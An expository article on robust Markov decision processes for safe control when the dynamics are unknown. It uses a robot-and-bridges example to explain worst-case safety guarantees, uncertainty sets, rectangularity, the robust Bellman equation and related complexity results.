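# Worst-case safety under unknown dynamics: why min-max guarantees are hard to compute, and the probabilistic alternatives

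## Safety as a probability when the dynamics are unknown

Safe control under unknown dynamics means choosing actions that keep a system out of dangerous states without knowing exactly how it will respond. Examples include a self-driving car carrying an unknown load and a robot operating in wind of unknown strength. Control engineers, operations researchers and computer scientists mostly model the problem as a Markov decision process. The strictest guarantee in this model comes from the policy that is safest under the worst dynamics still considered possible, and finding that policy is a min-max problem. Solving it can take an infeasible amount of computation, which is one reason researchers also work with guarantees that average over the possible dynamics or cover only most of them.

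### States, actions and the chance of staying safe

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule $P$, called the dynamics or transition kernel, that gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the state includes. For a moving robot, position alone is not enough, because its next position also depends on its speed.

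A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the widest class, history-dependent policies that may randomize, as maps from the whole history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and it is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each state. Stationary deterministic policies are the easiest to store, run and explain to the people who must use them.

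To bring in safety, one marks some of the states as unsafe (a collision, a fall) and fixes a horizon of $H$ steps. The safety probability of a policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$ is then

$$\sigma(\pi,P)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi,P}\left[\,s_t \text{ is safe for every } t=0,1,\dots,H\,\right].$$

The probability of staying safe is defined over a particular time horizon. *EigenSafe* (2025), a paper on robot safety, points out that this probability can never rise as the horizon grows. Even a system that survives each step with probability 0.999 has only about a 0.37 probability of surviving a thousand steps.

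Most of the theory of MDPs concerns expected rewards, so it helps that a safety probability can be written as one. The first step is to make every unsafe state absorbing, meaning that the system can never leave it. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) does this because a system could otherwise enter an unsafe state, return, and still be counted as safe. The system then receives a reward of 1 if it is in a safe state at step $H$, and 0 otherwise. Every safe run receives 1 and every other run receives 0, so the expected reward equals the safety probability. One can also assign a cost of 1 to the first entry into an unsafe state, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of failure. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) uses a version with costs at each stage.

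When $P$ is known, working backwards from the horizon gives the best policy. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest achievable probability of staying safe from step $t$ to the end, starting in state $s$. Unsafe states have value 0 at every step, safe states have value 1 at step $H$, and for a safe state at an earlier step

$$V_t(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

The best action is the one that attains the maximum. This method, dynamic programming, yields a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the step number. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that no policy with memory or randomness does better. If the state includes the step number, the policy is stationary.

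Many results about MDPs concern discounted reward, in which a reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. But a fall at step 50 is as bad as a fall at step 2. Grand-Clément notes that results for discounted reward also apply to a finite horizon if each state belongs to a single step, because one can then scale up the rewards at each step to cancel the discount.

### A robot and two bridges

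We can compare the guarantees with a small example. A robot must get to the other side of a river. It can cross two bridges with an island between them, or take a detour by land. The wind strength $w$ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.1, and it stays the same for the whole trip. On the first bridge, the wind pushes the robot towards an open edge. On the second, it pushes the robot against a railing, so a stronger wind helps.

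| Where the robot is | What it does | Probability of arriving safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near bank | crosses the first bridge to the island | $1-w$ |
| Island | crosses the second bridge to the far bank | $0.9+w$ |
| Near bank | takes the detour to the far bank | 0.88 |

A fall is the only unsafe state, and it is absorbing. The robot cannot turn back from the island, so its only decision is at the near bank, where it has two deterministic policies, taking the bridges or taking the detour. Given $w$, the outcomes of the two crossings are independent.

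Each crossing, taken alone, succeeds with a probability between 0.9 and 1. But the same $w$ appears in both rows, and a wind that lowers one crossing's probability of success raises the other's. Uncertainty is shared when one unknown quantity affects the dynamics at several states.

### Chance and ignorance

Even a robot that knew $w$ exactly could fall, so ignorance of $w$ is only one of two kinds of uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) separates them with the example of a car. If the same force is applied to the car many times, it will not reach the same speed each time, because of small random effects that nobody can track. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, and the transition probabilities of an MDP describe it. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, that is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, and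 weighing the car would remove it. Unknown dynamics combine the two, because the controller does not know the transition probabilities.

The two can be impossible to tell apart on a single trip. Compare a wind known to be 0.05 with a wind that is either 0 or 0.1 with equal probability. In both cases the robot gets over the first bridge with probability 0.95. But over a thousand crossings in the same wind, the known wind causes about 50 falls, while the unknown one causes either none or about 100.

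The variance of the outcome splits along the same line. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) uses the standard decomposition, in which $G$ is the reward and $M$ the unknown MDP:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid M)\big]}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

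For the first bridge with unknown wind and a reward of 1 for a safe crossing, the chance term is 0.045 and the ignorance term is 0.0025. With enough data, the ignorance term falls to zero, and the chance term becomes 0 if the air is still or 0.09 if the wind is at full strength.

Badings and colleagues object to the simpler approach of estimating the dynamics once and running the backward calculation as if the estimate were true, because estimates from data carry statistical error and the optimal policy is usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. Not knowing the dynamics also changes what a good policy looks like, because past transitions, which are useless to a controller that knows $P$, become evidence about it. In one example from Badings and colleagues, the controller doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and it can be sure of reaching its target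 in both only by using memory or by randomizing.

### An uncertainty set or a belief

There are two standard ways to represent uncertainty about the dynamics. The first is an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of dynamics still considered possible, with no probabilities attached. An MDP with such a set in place of a single $P$ is called a robust MDP. For the two bridges, $\mathcal{U}$ contains one transition kernel for each $w$ between 0 and 0.1. The second is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. It is usually a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior distribution chosen before seeing any data and then reweighted by how well each candidate explains the data.

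The same data can produce either an uncertainty set or a belief. Suppose the robot's engineers run 50 trial crossings of the first bridge in the prevailing wind, and the robot never falls. If the wind is $w$, the probability of no falls is $(1-w)^{50}$. The engineers can get an uncertainty set by discarding every $w$ for which this probability is below 5%, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.058. They can get a belief by starting from a uniform prior between 0 and 0.1 and multiplying it by $(1-w)^{50}$. The resulting posterior is densest at $w=0$, decreases towards 0.1 and has a mean of about 0.019.

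Evidence from these trials that the first bridge is safe also counts against the safety of the second bridge, which no one has tested. The two bridges share the wind, so a cap of 0.058 on $w$ caps the success probability of the second crossing at 0.958.

The belief contains more information than the set because it gives each wind a weight, with 0.01 far more plausible than 0.05. The engineers can derive a set from the belief, such as the winds from 0 to about 0.055, which hold 95% of the posterior. To get a belief from a set, they have to add a prior, and whether that is justified is disputed. Badings and colleagues argue that nothing justifies treating the mass of the car as random without information about how likely its different values are. Bayesian decision theory instead assumes that a decision-maker always has some prior and should choose the policy with the highest expected value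 under the posterior. After fifty clean crossings, the prior has little effect at the first bridge, but it can matter a great deal in problems with thousands of unknown probabilities and few observations of each.

A policy can be scored by its worst case over a set of possible dynamics, by its average under a belief about them, or by something between the two. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities as random variables and scores a policy with a risk measure, a rule that condenses a random return into a single number. Certain risk measures reproduce several existing models of ignorance. Only some risk measures are compatible with backward calculation of the kind shown above, so the choice of measure also affects how policies can be computed.

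### What it means for a problem to be hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists treat this as the rough boundary of what is feasible. A problem can be solvable in polynomial time even if it has a huge number of candidate solutions. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$ stationary deterministic policies, about $10^{30}$, but the backward recursion needs only about 20,000 multiplications per step of the horizon. For discounted reward, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) gives the standard argument that linear programming finds the optimum in polynomial time. Complexity theorists usually phrase such problems as yes-or-no questions, in this case whether there is a policy whose value is at least some threshold.

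Other problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs in an instant, but finding such a list seems hard because there are far too many groups of 300 to try. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for all of them.

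The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is by reduction, which avoids examining every problem in NP. A reduction is a quick, mechanical translation of each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. In the Facebook problem, swapping every friendship for a non-friendship and vice versa turns a group of 300 mutual friends into a group of 300 mutual strangers. Anyone who could find large groups of strangers quickly could therefore find large groups of friends quickly, so the strangers problem is at least as hard. Translating the new problem into a known hard one would not prove that the new problem is hard, since easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

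A reduction also shows only that the target problem is at least as hard as the source problem. Pérez translates parity games, a kind of two-player game, into robust MDPs. Whether parity games have a polynomial-time algorithm is a long-standing open question. The translation shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for those robust MDPs would settle this question, but it does not show that the robust MDPs are NP-hard.

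All of this assumes that P and NP are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved the analogous conjecture for algebraic computation. An NP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

It does not mean that a problem takes exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis made such a claim about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables each. It held that for some constant $c>0$ every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the hypothesis false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts,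 and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave a second refutation. The new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time and have had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

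Hardness also concerns the worst instances of a class of problems. It rules out a fast algorithm that solves every instance correctly, but it doesn't imply that the instances a particular engineer has to solve are hard. In Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow remarks that algorithms for NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP) have become so good that people rarely meet an instance they cannot solve unless they go looking for one. Robust MDPs with shared uncertainty are NP-hard as a class, but the two-bridge problem, which belongs to that class, has only one unknown and two policies and can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic.

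## The min-max formulation: the best policy against the worst plausible dynamics

The worst-case approach scores each policy by its lowest safety probability over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and then picks the policy with the highest score:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;\sigma(\pi,P).$$

If we count failures instead of successes, the same problem becomes a min-max problem, in which we choose the policy $\pi$ to minimize the largest value of $1-\sigma(\pi,P)$ over the dynamics $P\in\mathcal{U}$. The inner problem, finding the worst dynamics for a fixed policy, is the evaluation problem. Grand-Clément proves that the evaluation problem always has a solution if $\mathcal{U}$ is closed, and that a best policy also exists, although it may have to depend on the history.

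The minimum is over dynamics only, and the score still averages over chance outcomes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) distinguishes this from a harsher criterion that scores a policy by its worst possible run. The harsher criterion would not help the robot at the river choose a route, because the robot could fall on either one and every policy would score 0.

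### From data to a policy

The uncertainty set usually comes from data. For each state and action, engineers count how often each next state followed, which gives a vector of observed frequencies $f$ from $n$ trials. They then keep every distribution $p$ that fits the counts well enough. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, keep those under which the observed counts are sufficiently likely, which amounts to the condition

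$$D(f\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'} f(s')\log\frac{f(s')}{p(s')}\;\le\;\gamma .$$

$D$ is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) uses $D(p\,\|\,f)$ instead and takes the bound from a large-sample approximation, as a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by $2n$. The bound is therefore inversely proportional to $n$, the number of trials.

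Swapping $p$ and $f$ matters for safety because the data may contain no failures at all, as with the 50 clean crossings of the first bridge. In that case $D(p\,\|\,f)$ is infinite for any $p$ that allows a fall, so Iyengar's set would contain only a perfectly safe bridge. $D(f\,\|\,p)$ equals $-\log(1-w)$, and with the same bound at 95% confidence it admits winds up to 0.038. This set is still too narrow, because it excludes a wind of 0.05, which would produce 50 clean crossings about 7.7% of the time. The exact test, which gave a limit of 0.058, includes that wind.

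Once the set is fixed, one solves the evaluation problem for each policy. For the two bridges, take the full range of winds from 0 to 0.1. The detour is worth 0.88 in any wind. The bridges are worth

$$(1-w)(0.9+w)=0.9+0.1w-w^2 .$$

This is a downward-opening parabola that peaks at 0.9025 when $w=0.05$, so it is lowest at the ends of the range. In still air the first crossing is certain to succeed and the second succeeds with probability 0.9. At full wind these probabilities are swapped. The bridges therefore have a worst-case success probability of 0.90, which is higher than the detour's. Choosing at random between the two routes gives a worst case below 0.90, and memory does not help because the robot makes only one decision, at the start.

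The 50 trial crossings don't improve this figure. They rule out strong winds but not still air, in which the bridges are worth exactly 0.90.

Larger problems can be much harder to evaluate. The safety probability multiplies transition probabilities along each path, so it can be a high-degree polynomial in an unknown that appears at many steps. This suggests why the evaluation problem can be NP-hard.

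### Who moves first

In the max-min problem the policy comes first. An imaginary adversary, often called nature, sees the policy and then picks the dynamics that are worst for it. If the order is reversed, the controller knows the dynamics before it chooses a policy. Extra knowledge cannot hurt the controller, so

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\sigma(\pi,P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\max_{\pi}\sigma(\pi,P).$$

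For the two bridges, both sides equal 0.90, since the bridges are the better route in every wind. Now suppose the bridges stand side by side and each crosses the whole river, with success probabilities $1-w$ and $0.9+w$. A robot that commits to one bridge can guarantee only 0.90, because the first is at its worst in full wind and the second in still air. A robot that knew the wind would take the better bridge and succeed with probability at least 0.95.

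The robot can close this gap by tossing a fair coin to choose its bridge, which gives it a 0.95 probability of success in any wind. This works because the adversary knows the policy but not how the coin will land. If the wind could depend on which bridge the robot had picked, the guarantee would fall back to 0.90. Grand-Clément shows that, for stationary policies, the two orders give the same value exactly when some policy and kernel are best responses to each other. Here, these are the fair coin and a wind of 0.05, which makes both bridges equally safe.

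The min-max formulation treats the unknown dynamics as an adversary because engineers have to fix the policy before they know the true dynamics. It doesn't assume that disturbances such as wind actually adapt to the robot's policy. A bound that holds for the worst dynamics in the set also holds for all the others.

### What the computed value guarantees

Let $P^*$ be the true dynamics. Suppose that the procedure that turns data into a set $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$ captures $P^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy computed from $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$, and $\hat z$ its worst-case safety probability. Whenever $P^*$ is in the set, it is one of the kernels over which $\hat z$ is the minimum, so $\sigma(\hat\pi,P^*)\ge\hat z$. Therefore

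$$\Pr\big[\sigma(\hat\pi,P^*)\ge\hat z\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[P^*\in\hat{\mathcal{U}}\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build their model around this guarantee, using a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability fixed in advance.

It is easy to confuse $\delta$ with $1-\hat z$. The first is the chance that the set of plausible dynamics built from the data misses the true dynamics, and the second bounds the chance of an accident when the set contains them. If a procedure with 95% coverage always certifies a safety probability of at least 0.90, then the overall chance of an accident, judged before anyone collects the data, is at most $1-0.95\times0.90=0.145$. The coverage $1-\delta$ is the fraction of repeated datasets for which the procedure's set contains the true dynamics. Calculating the probability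 that one particular set contains them, given the data, requires a prior.

The guarantee covers all policies at once, so searching through $2^{100}$ of them does not lower its confidence level. This is not true of scores computed from a single estimate of the dynamics, because the policy with the best estimated score is likely to have a worse true score.

The policy $\hat\pi$ does not have to be optimal either. The guarantee holds for any policy, as long as $\hat z$ is no higher than that policy's true worst-case safety probability. An error in the evaluation problem is more dangerous, because a solver that stops before it finds the worst dynamics returns a safety probability that is too high.

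The coverage condition applies to the whole kernel, but Iyengar's confidence level applies to one state-action pair at a time. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has 200 such pairs. If each set independently covers the truth with probability 0.95, all 200 do so with probability about 0.00004. A simple remedy is to divide $\delta$ by 200 for each pair, which makes the sets much larger. Coverage is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. If the engineers wrongly assumed still air, their set would contain only $w=0$, but the 0.90 they computed for the two bridges would still hold in every wind up to 0.1.

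Enlarging the set can only lower the worst-case value, so more confidence means more caution. The first bridge alone shows how much, after 50 clean crossings:

| Confidence | Strongest wind in the set | Guaranteed success on the first bridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.045 | 0.955 |
| 95% | 0.058 | 0.942 |
| 99% | 0.088 | 0.912 |
| 99.9% | 0.100 | 0.900 |

In the last row, the trials alone would allow a wind of 0.129, and the limit of 0.1 comes from the engineers' prior knowledge. If the robot only had to reach the island, and a ferry would get it there with probability 0.93, it should take the bridge at 95% confidence and the ferry at 99%. The mathematics does not determine which level is right. More data makes the choice of level less important. After 500 clean crossings, even the 99% set includes winds only up to 0.009.

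### Fixed dynamics and changing dynamics

So far the adversary has picked one kernel and kept it for the whole run. Iyengar calls this the static model and contrasts it with a dynamic model, in which the adversary may pick a new kernel at every step. The dynamic adversary can still pick the same kernel every time, so it is at least as harmful as the static one.

An adversary that can change the kernel at each step can do far more harm than one that must keep it fixed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system has two states and earns a reward of 1 at each step when it stays in the same state. One kernel sends both states to the first state, another sends both to the second, and the uncertainty set consists of these two and their mixtures. An adversary that alternates between the two kernels makes the system switch states at every step, so the total reward is 0. With a fixed kernel and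 a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total reward is at least about 4.99.

If the dynamics are fixed, the controller can also learn about them. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. The controller doesn't know which is which, and it faces the same choice at every second step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a fair coin each time and earns 2.37. A policy that tosses the coin once, sees which state follows, and then always takes the good action earns 4.29. If an adversary can swap the actions between visits, the controller can't learn from the first result, and 2.37 is the best possible. The advantage of learning also disappears if the set includes every mixture of the two kernels, since both actions are equally good under the even mixture. In safety problems the controller usually has less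 chance to learn this way, because a failure ends the run and so it can learn only from harmless outcomes.

The static model suits an unknown but constant quantity, such as the load in a car or the friction in a robot's joints during a short task. The dynamic model suits gusty wind, other drivers, or a real opponent trying to cause harm. If the wind at the river could change while the robot was on the island, the worst case would be full wind on the first bridge and still air on the second, and the detour would become the safer route.

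Engineers often use the dynamic model even when they believe the dynamics are fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui explain that accurate confidence sets are much easier to build for fixed dynamics, but the resulting control problem seems hard to solve, whereas a variant of dynamic programming solves the time-varying one. So they build the set as if the dynamics were fixed and then let the adversary vary them. This errs on the side of safety, because the computed value can only be too low. They also prove that with discounted costs, the gap between the two models vanishes as the horizon grows if the adversary can choose each state's probabilities separately.

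That result helps little with safety over a finite horizon, where nothing is discounted. The backward calculation treats the same place at two different steps as two different states. If the dynamics are fixed, those two states have the same unknown transition probabilities, so an algorithm that takes the worst case separately at each is using the dynamic model instead.

### Where the formulation comes from

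Robust MDPs go back to Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They treated the unknown probabilities both as a game against nature and as a Bayesian problem, and connected the two: the policies for the best and the worst case supply upper and lower bounds in a search for the Bayesian optimum. According to Grand-Clément, they also noticed how closely the game resembles the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953, in which two players jointly steer a random system. (In continuous time, control engineers study a similar contest as a differential game.)

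Iyengar criticizes this early work for taking the uncertainty set as given, without explaining how to construct it. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities*, came closer to an explanation by describing the set with linear inequalities, which they thought well suited to statistical confidence limits. The modern theory dates from two papers, Iyengar (2005) in *Mathematics of Operations Research* and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The two projects overlapped, and Iyengar's earlier report credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with first finding sets that are statistically grounded and require little computation. It also says that their 2002 report gave the robust version of the backward recursion without justifying it. Their later account includes a theorem that justifies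 it. The recursion, called robust dynamic programming, works when the uncertainty is independent across states.

### The case for guarding against the worst

A worst-case guarantee needs no prior. Nilim and El Ghaoui object that a Bayesian method requires a complete prior distribution over the transition matrix, which engineers rarely have. The guarantee is also useful to people who do have priors, because a policy's average safety probability under any belief that puts all its weight on $\mathcal{U}$ is at least its worst-case value. No higher number is a lower bound for every such belief. A regulator, a manufacturer and a passenger with different beliefs about the wind can therefore all accept 0.90 as a lower bound for the bridges if they agree on the wind's range.

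The min-max formulation also does not let greater safety in one possible system make up for less safety in another. Suppose that rare conditions have a probability of 5%. One policy is safe with probability 0.999 in ordinary conditions and 0.5 in rare ones, and another is safe with probability 0.97 in both. The averages are 0.974 and 0.970, so averaging favors the first policy. But an operator who uses it to send out a thousand robots under the same conditions accepts a one-in-twenty chance of losing about 500 of them. The extra safety in ordinary conditions does not help the robots that meet the rare ones, and the same is true of patients when the unknown dynamics are those of a disease. If the unknown is an opponent's behavior, the opponent may choose exactly the case that was assumed to be unlikely.

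These arguments are strong when one can specify the set with confidence. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, credit the worst-case approach with tremendous success in aerospace, and consider it suitable when engineers can bound the disturbances with enough certainty, the bounds don't shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy isn't too cautious to use. The policy can then depend heavily on where the boundary lies. With a limit of 0.1, the analysis gives full weight to a wind of 0.1, however improbable, and ignores a wind of 0.101.

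## When the worst case can be computed: uncertainty that is independent across states

An ordinary MDP is easy to solve because the controller's choice at one state does not restrict its choices at others, so backward recursion can choose the best action at each state separately. The worst-case problem is also easy when the adversary can choose the dynamics at each state independently. Whether it can depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

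### Rectangular sets

Let $P_s$ stand for the transition probabilities out of state $s$, with one distribution for each action. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over states,

$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{U}_s ,$$

where $\mathcal{U}_s$ contains the possible values of $P_s$. The adversary can then pick any member of $\mathcal{U}_s$ at state $s$, whatever it picks elsewhere. The set is sa-rectangular if it is a product over state-action pairs, $\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$, so that the adversary can also choose separately for each action. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular. The name comes from geometry: inside a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, knowing a point's horizontal position does not narrow down its vertical position.

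Grand-Clément's test is to combine any two kernels in the set, using the first at some states and the second at the others. The set is s-rectangular exactly when the combined kernel always belongs to it. The set for the two bridges with an island between them fails this test. If we use the full-wind kernel at the near bank and the still-air kernel on the island, both crossings succeed with probability 0.9, and no single wind produces that combination.

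The uncertainty in the side-by-side bridges example is independent across states, because the robot takes both actions from the near bank and no other state has uncertain transitions. The set is therefore s-rectangular, but it is not sa-rectangular because both actions depend on the same wind. This is why tossing a coin could guarantee 0.95 instead of 0.90.

In applications, engineers usually put a separate ball around each estimated distribution $\hat p$, which makes the set sa-rectangular. An $L_1$ ball limits the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $\hat p$, an $L_\infty$ ball limits the largest single difference, and an $L_2$ ball limits the Euclidean distance. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs*, defend sa-rectangularity because the data often consist of separate samples for each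 state and action. This argument is good when the estimates come from a table of counts, but poor when a single physical quantity, such as wind or friction, affects many entries of the table.

### The evaluation problem as the adversary's own MDP

Suppose that the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, and fix a stationary policy $\pi$. The evaluation problem is now an ordinary MDP with the adversary as its controller. The states are the same as before. The adversary's "action" at state $s$ is a member $P_s$ of $\mathcal{U}_s$, and after it the system moves to $s'$ with probability

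$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,P_s(a,s').$$

The adversary receives a reward of 1 when the system first enters an unsafe state. A stationary deterministic policy for the adversary chooses one $P_s$ for each state. Because $\mathcal{U}$ is a product, these policies are exactly the kernels in $\mathcal{U}$, so the adversary's best policy is the worst kernel.

Grand-Clément proves this correspondence for discounted reward and any compact (closed and bounded) s-rectangular set. The set does not have to be convex, so it may leave out mixtures of its members. It follows that a single kernel is the worst from every starting state, and that the standard MDP algorithms all apply. The adversary may have infinitely many actions, but finding the worst one is still easy when the set is simple, because the expected value of the next state is linear in $P_s$.

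Without the product structure, the adversary's choice at one state limits its choices at others. The recursion cannot account for these limits, so the worst choices at each state may not together form a kernel in the set.

### The robust Bellman equation

The controller's own choice adds a maximum. For a safety probability and an sa-rectangular set, the values at unsafe states and at step $H$ are the same as for known dynamics, and for a safe state at an earlier step

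$$V_t(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

This is the robust Bellman equation, which differs from the recursion for known dynamics only in the minimum. Applying it in $H$ sweeps through the states gives the exact best worst-case safety probability if the adversary can change the dynamics between steps.

If the set is only s-rectangular, the controller has to choose a probability distribution $q$ over actions before the adversary responds:

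$$V_t(s)=\max_{q}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{U}_s}\;\sum_a q(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

For discounted reward, Grand-Clément describes which policies are optimal for each kind of set. With a compact sa-rectangular set, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. With a compact, convex, s-rectangular set, some stationary policy is optimal, but it may have to randomize, over at most $d+1$ actions at each state, where $d$ is the dimension of $\mathcal{U}_s$. For the side-by-side bridges, $\mathcal{U}_s$ is a line segment, so two actions are enough. If an s-rectangular set is not convex, the recursion still finds the best stationary policy, but a policy with memory may beat it. The controller that tossed a coin once and learned from the result took advantage of such a set, which contained two kernels but none of their mixtures.

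A discounted problem has no last step from which to work backwards. Robust value iteration starts instead from an arbitrary guess $v^0$ and applies the robust Bellman equation over and over:

$$v^{k+1}(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^k(s')\big).$$

If two guesses differ by at most $d$ at every state, their averages under any $p$ also differ by at most $d$. Taking a minimum or a maximum can't widen the gap, and the factor $\gamma$ shrinks it. Each sweep therefore brings the guess closer to the true value $v^*$:

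$$\max_s|v^k(s)-v^*(s)|\;\le\;\gamma^k\,\max_s|v^0(s)-v^*(s)| .$$

This is the same rate as for known dynamics. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 sweeps when $\gamma=0.9$ and at most 688 when $\gamma=0.99$. The computation can stop once another sweep would change no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, because the current values are then within $\varepsilon$ of the true values. A policy that acts on those current values loses at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $18\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $198\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

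### One backup by hand

A backup is one application of the equation at one state. Suppose that a robot on a cliff path can walk quickly, and that this leads to one of three places. Engineers have estimated the probabilities and put an $L_1$ ball of radius $\delta=0.1$ around them:

$$\mathcal{U}_{s,a}=\Big\{p:\ \sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le 0.1\Big\}.$$

| Next place | Its value $V_{t+1}$ | Estimated probability | Worst probability in the ball |
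| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle of the path | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Edge of the path | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom of the cliff | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The adversary lowers the value most by moving probability from the best successor to the worst. Moving an amount $m$ changes two entries by $m$ each, which uses $2m$ of the radius, so the adversary can move at most $\delta/2=0.05$. The estimated value is $0.70+0.25\times0.90=0.925$, and the worst-case value is $0.65+0.25\times0.90=0.875$. The loss is the amount moved times the difference in value between the best and worst successors, here $0.05\times1$.

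Suppose the robot can also walk slowly, with estimated probabilities of 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02 for the same three places. The engineers have much more data on slow walking, so the radius is only 0.02. The estimated value is 0.902. In the worst case, 0.01 of probability moves from the middle of the path to the bottom of the cliff, which lowers the value to 0.892. A controller that used only the estimated probabilities would walk quickly, while the robust controller walks slowly and sets $V_t(s)=0.892$. The robust backup penalizes an action for uncertainty in its transition probabilities, but only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value.

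If the best successor runs out of probability, the adversary continues with the second best. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort-and-shift procedure for $L_1$ balls. A similar procedure works for $L_\infty$ balls, where the change in each entry is capped. Sorting the $n$ successors takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations, and the rest takes on the order of $n$.

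An $L_1$ ball also accounts for failures missing from the data. If the data contain no falls but the engineers list a fall as a possible successor state, the adversary can still assign it probability $\delta/2$.

### How much computation it takes

Worst-case safety over $H$ steps takes little computation with $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ balls. An MDP with 100 states and two actions needs 200 sorts of at most 100 numbers at each step. Discounted problems and balls of other shapes raise harder questions, several of which researchers answered in 2026. Those results concern the exact value, which value iteration only approaches.

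Robust policy iteration can reach the exact value. It computes the worst-case value of the current policy, switches every state to the action with the best robust backup, and repeats until nothing changes. With an sa-rectangular set, it only has to consider finitely many deterministic policies, so it stops at an optimal one. The theoretical question is how many rounds this takes.

Pérez answers this question for sa-rectangular sets whose $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ are polytopes, meaning bounded sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Each evaluation is then a linear program of polynomial size, and the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Robust policy iteration therefore runs in polynomial time if the discount factor $\gamma$ is fixed. Fixing $\gamma$ matters because a discount factor of 0.999999 takes only a few digits to write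 down but makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ a million.

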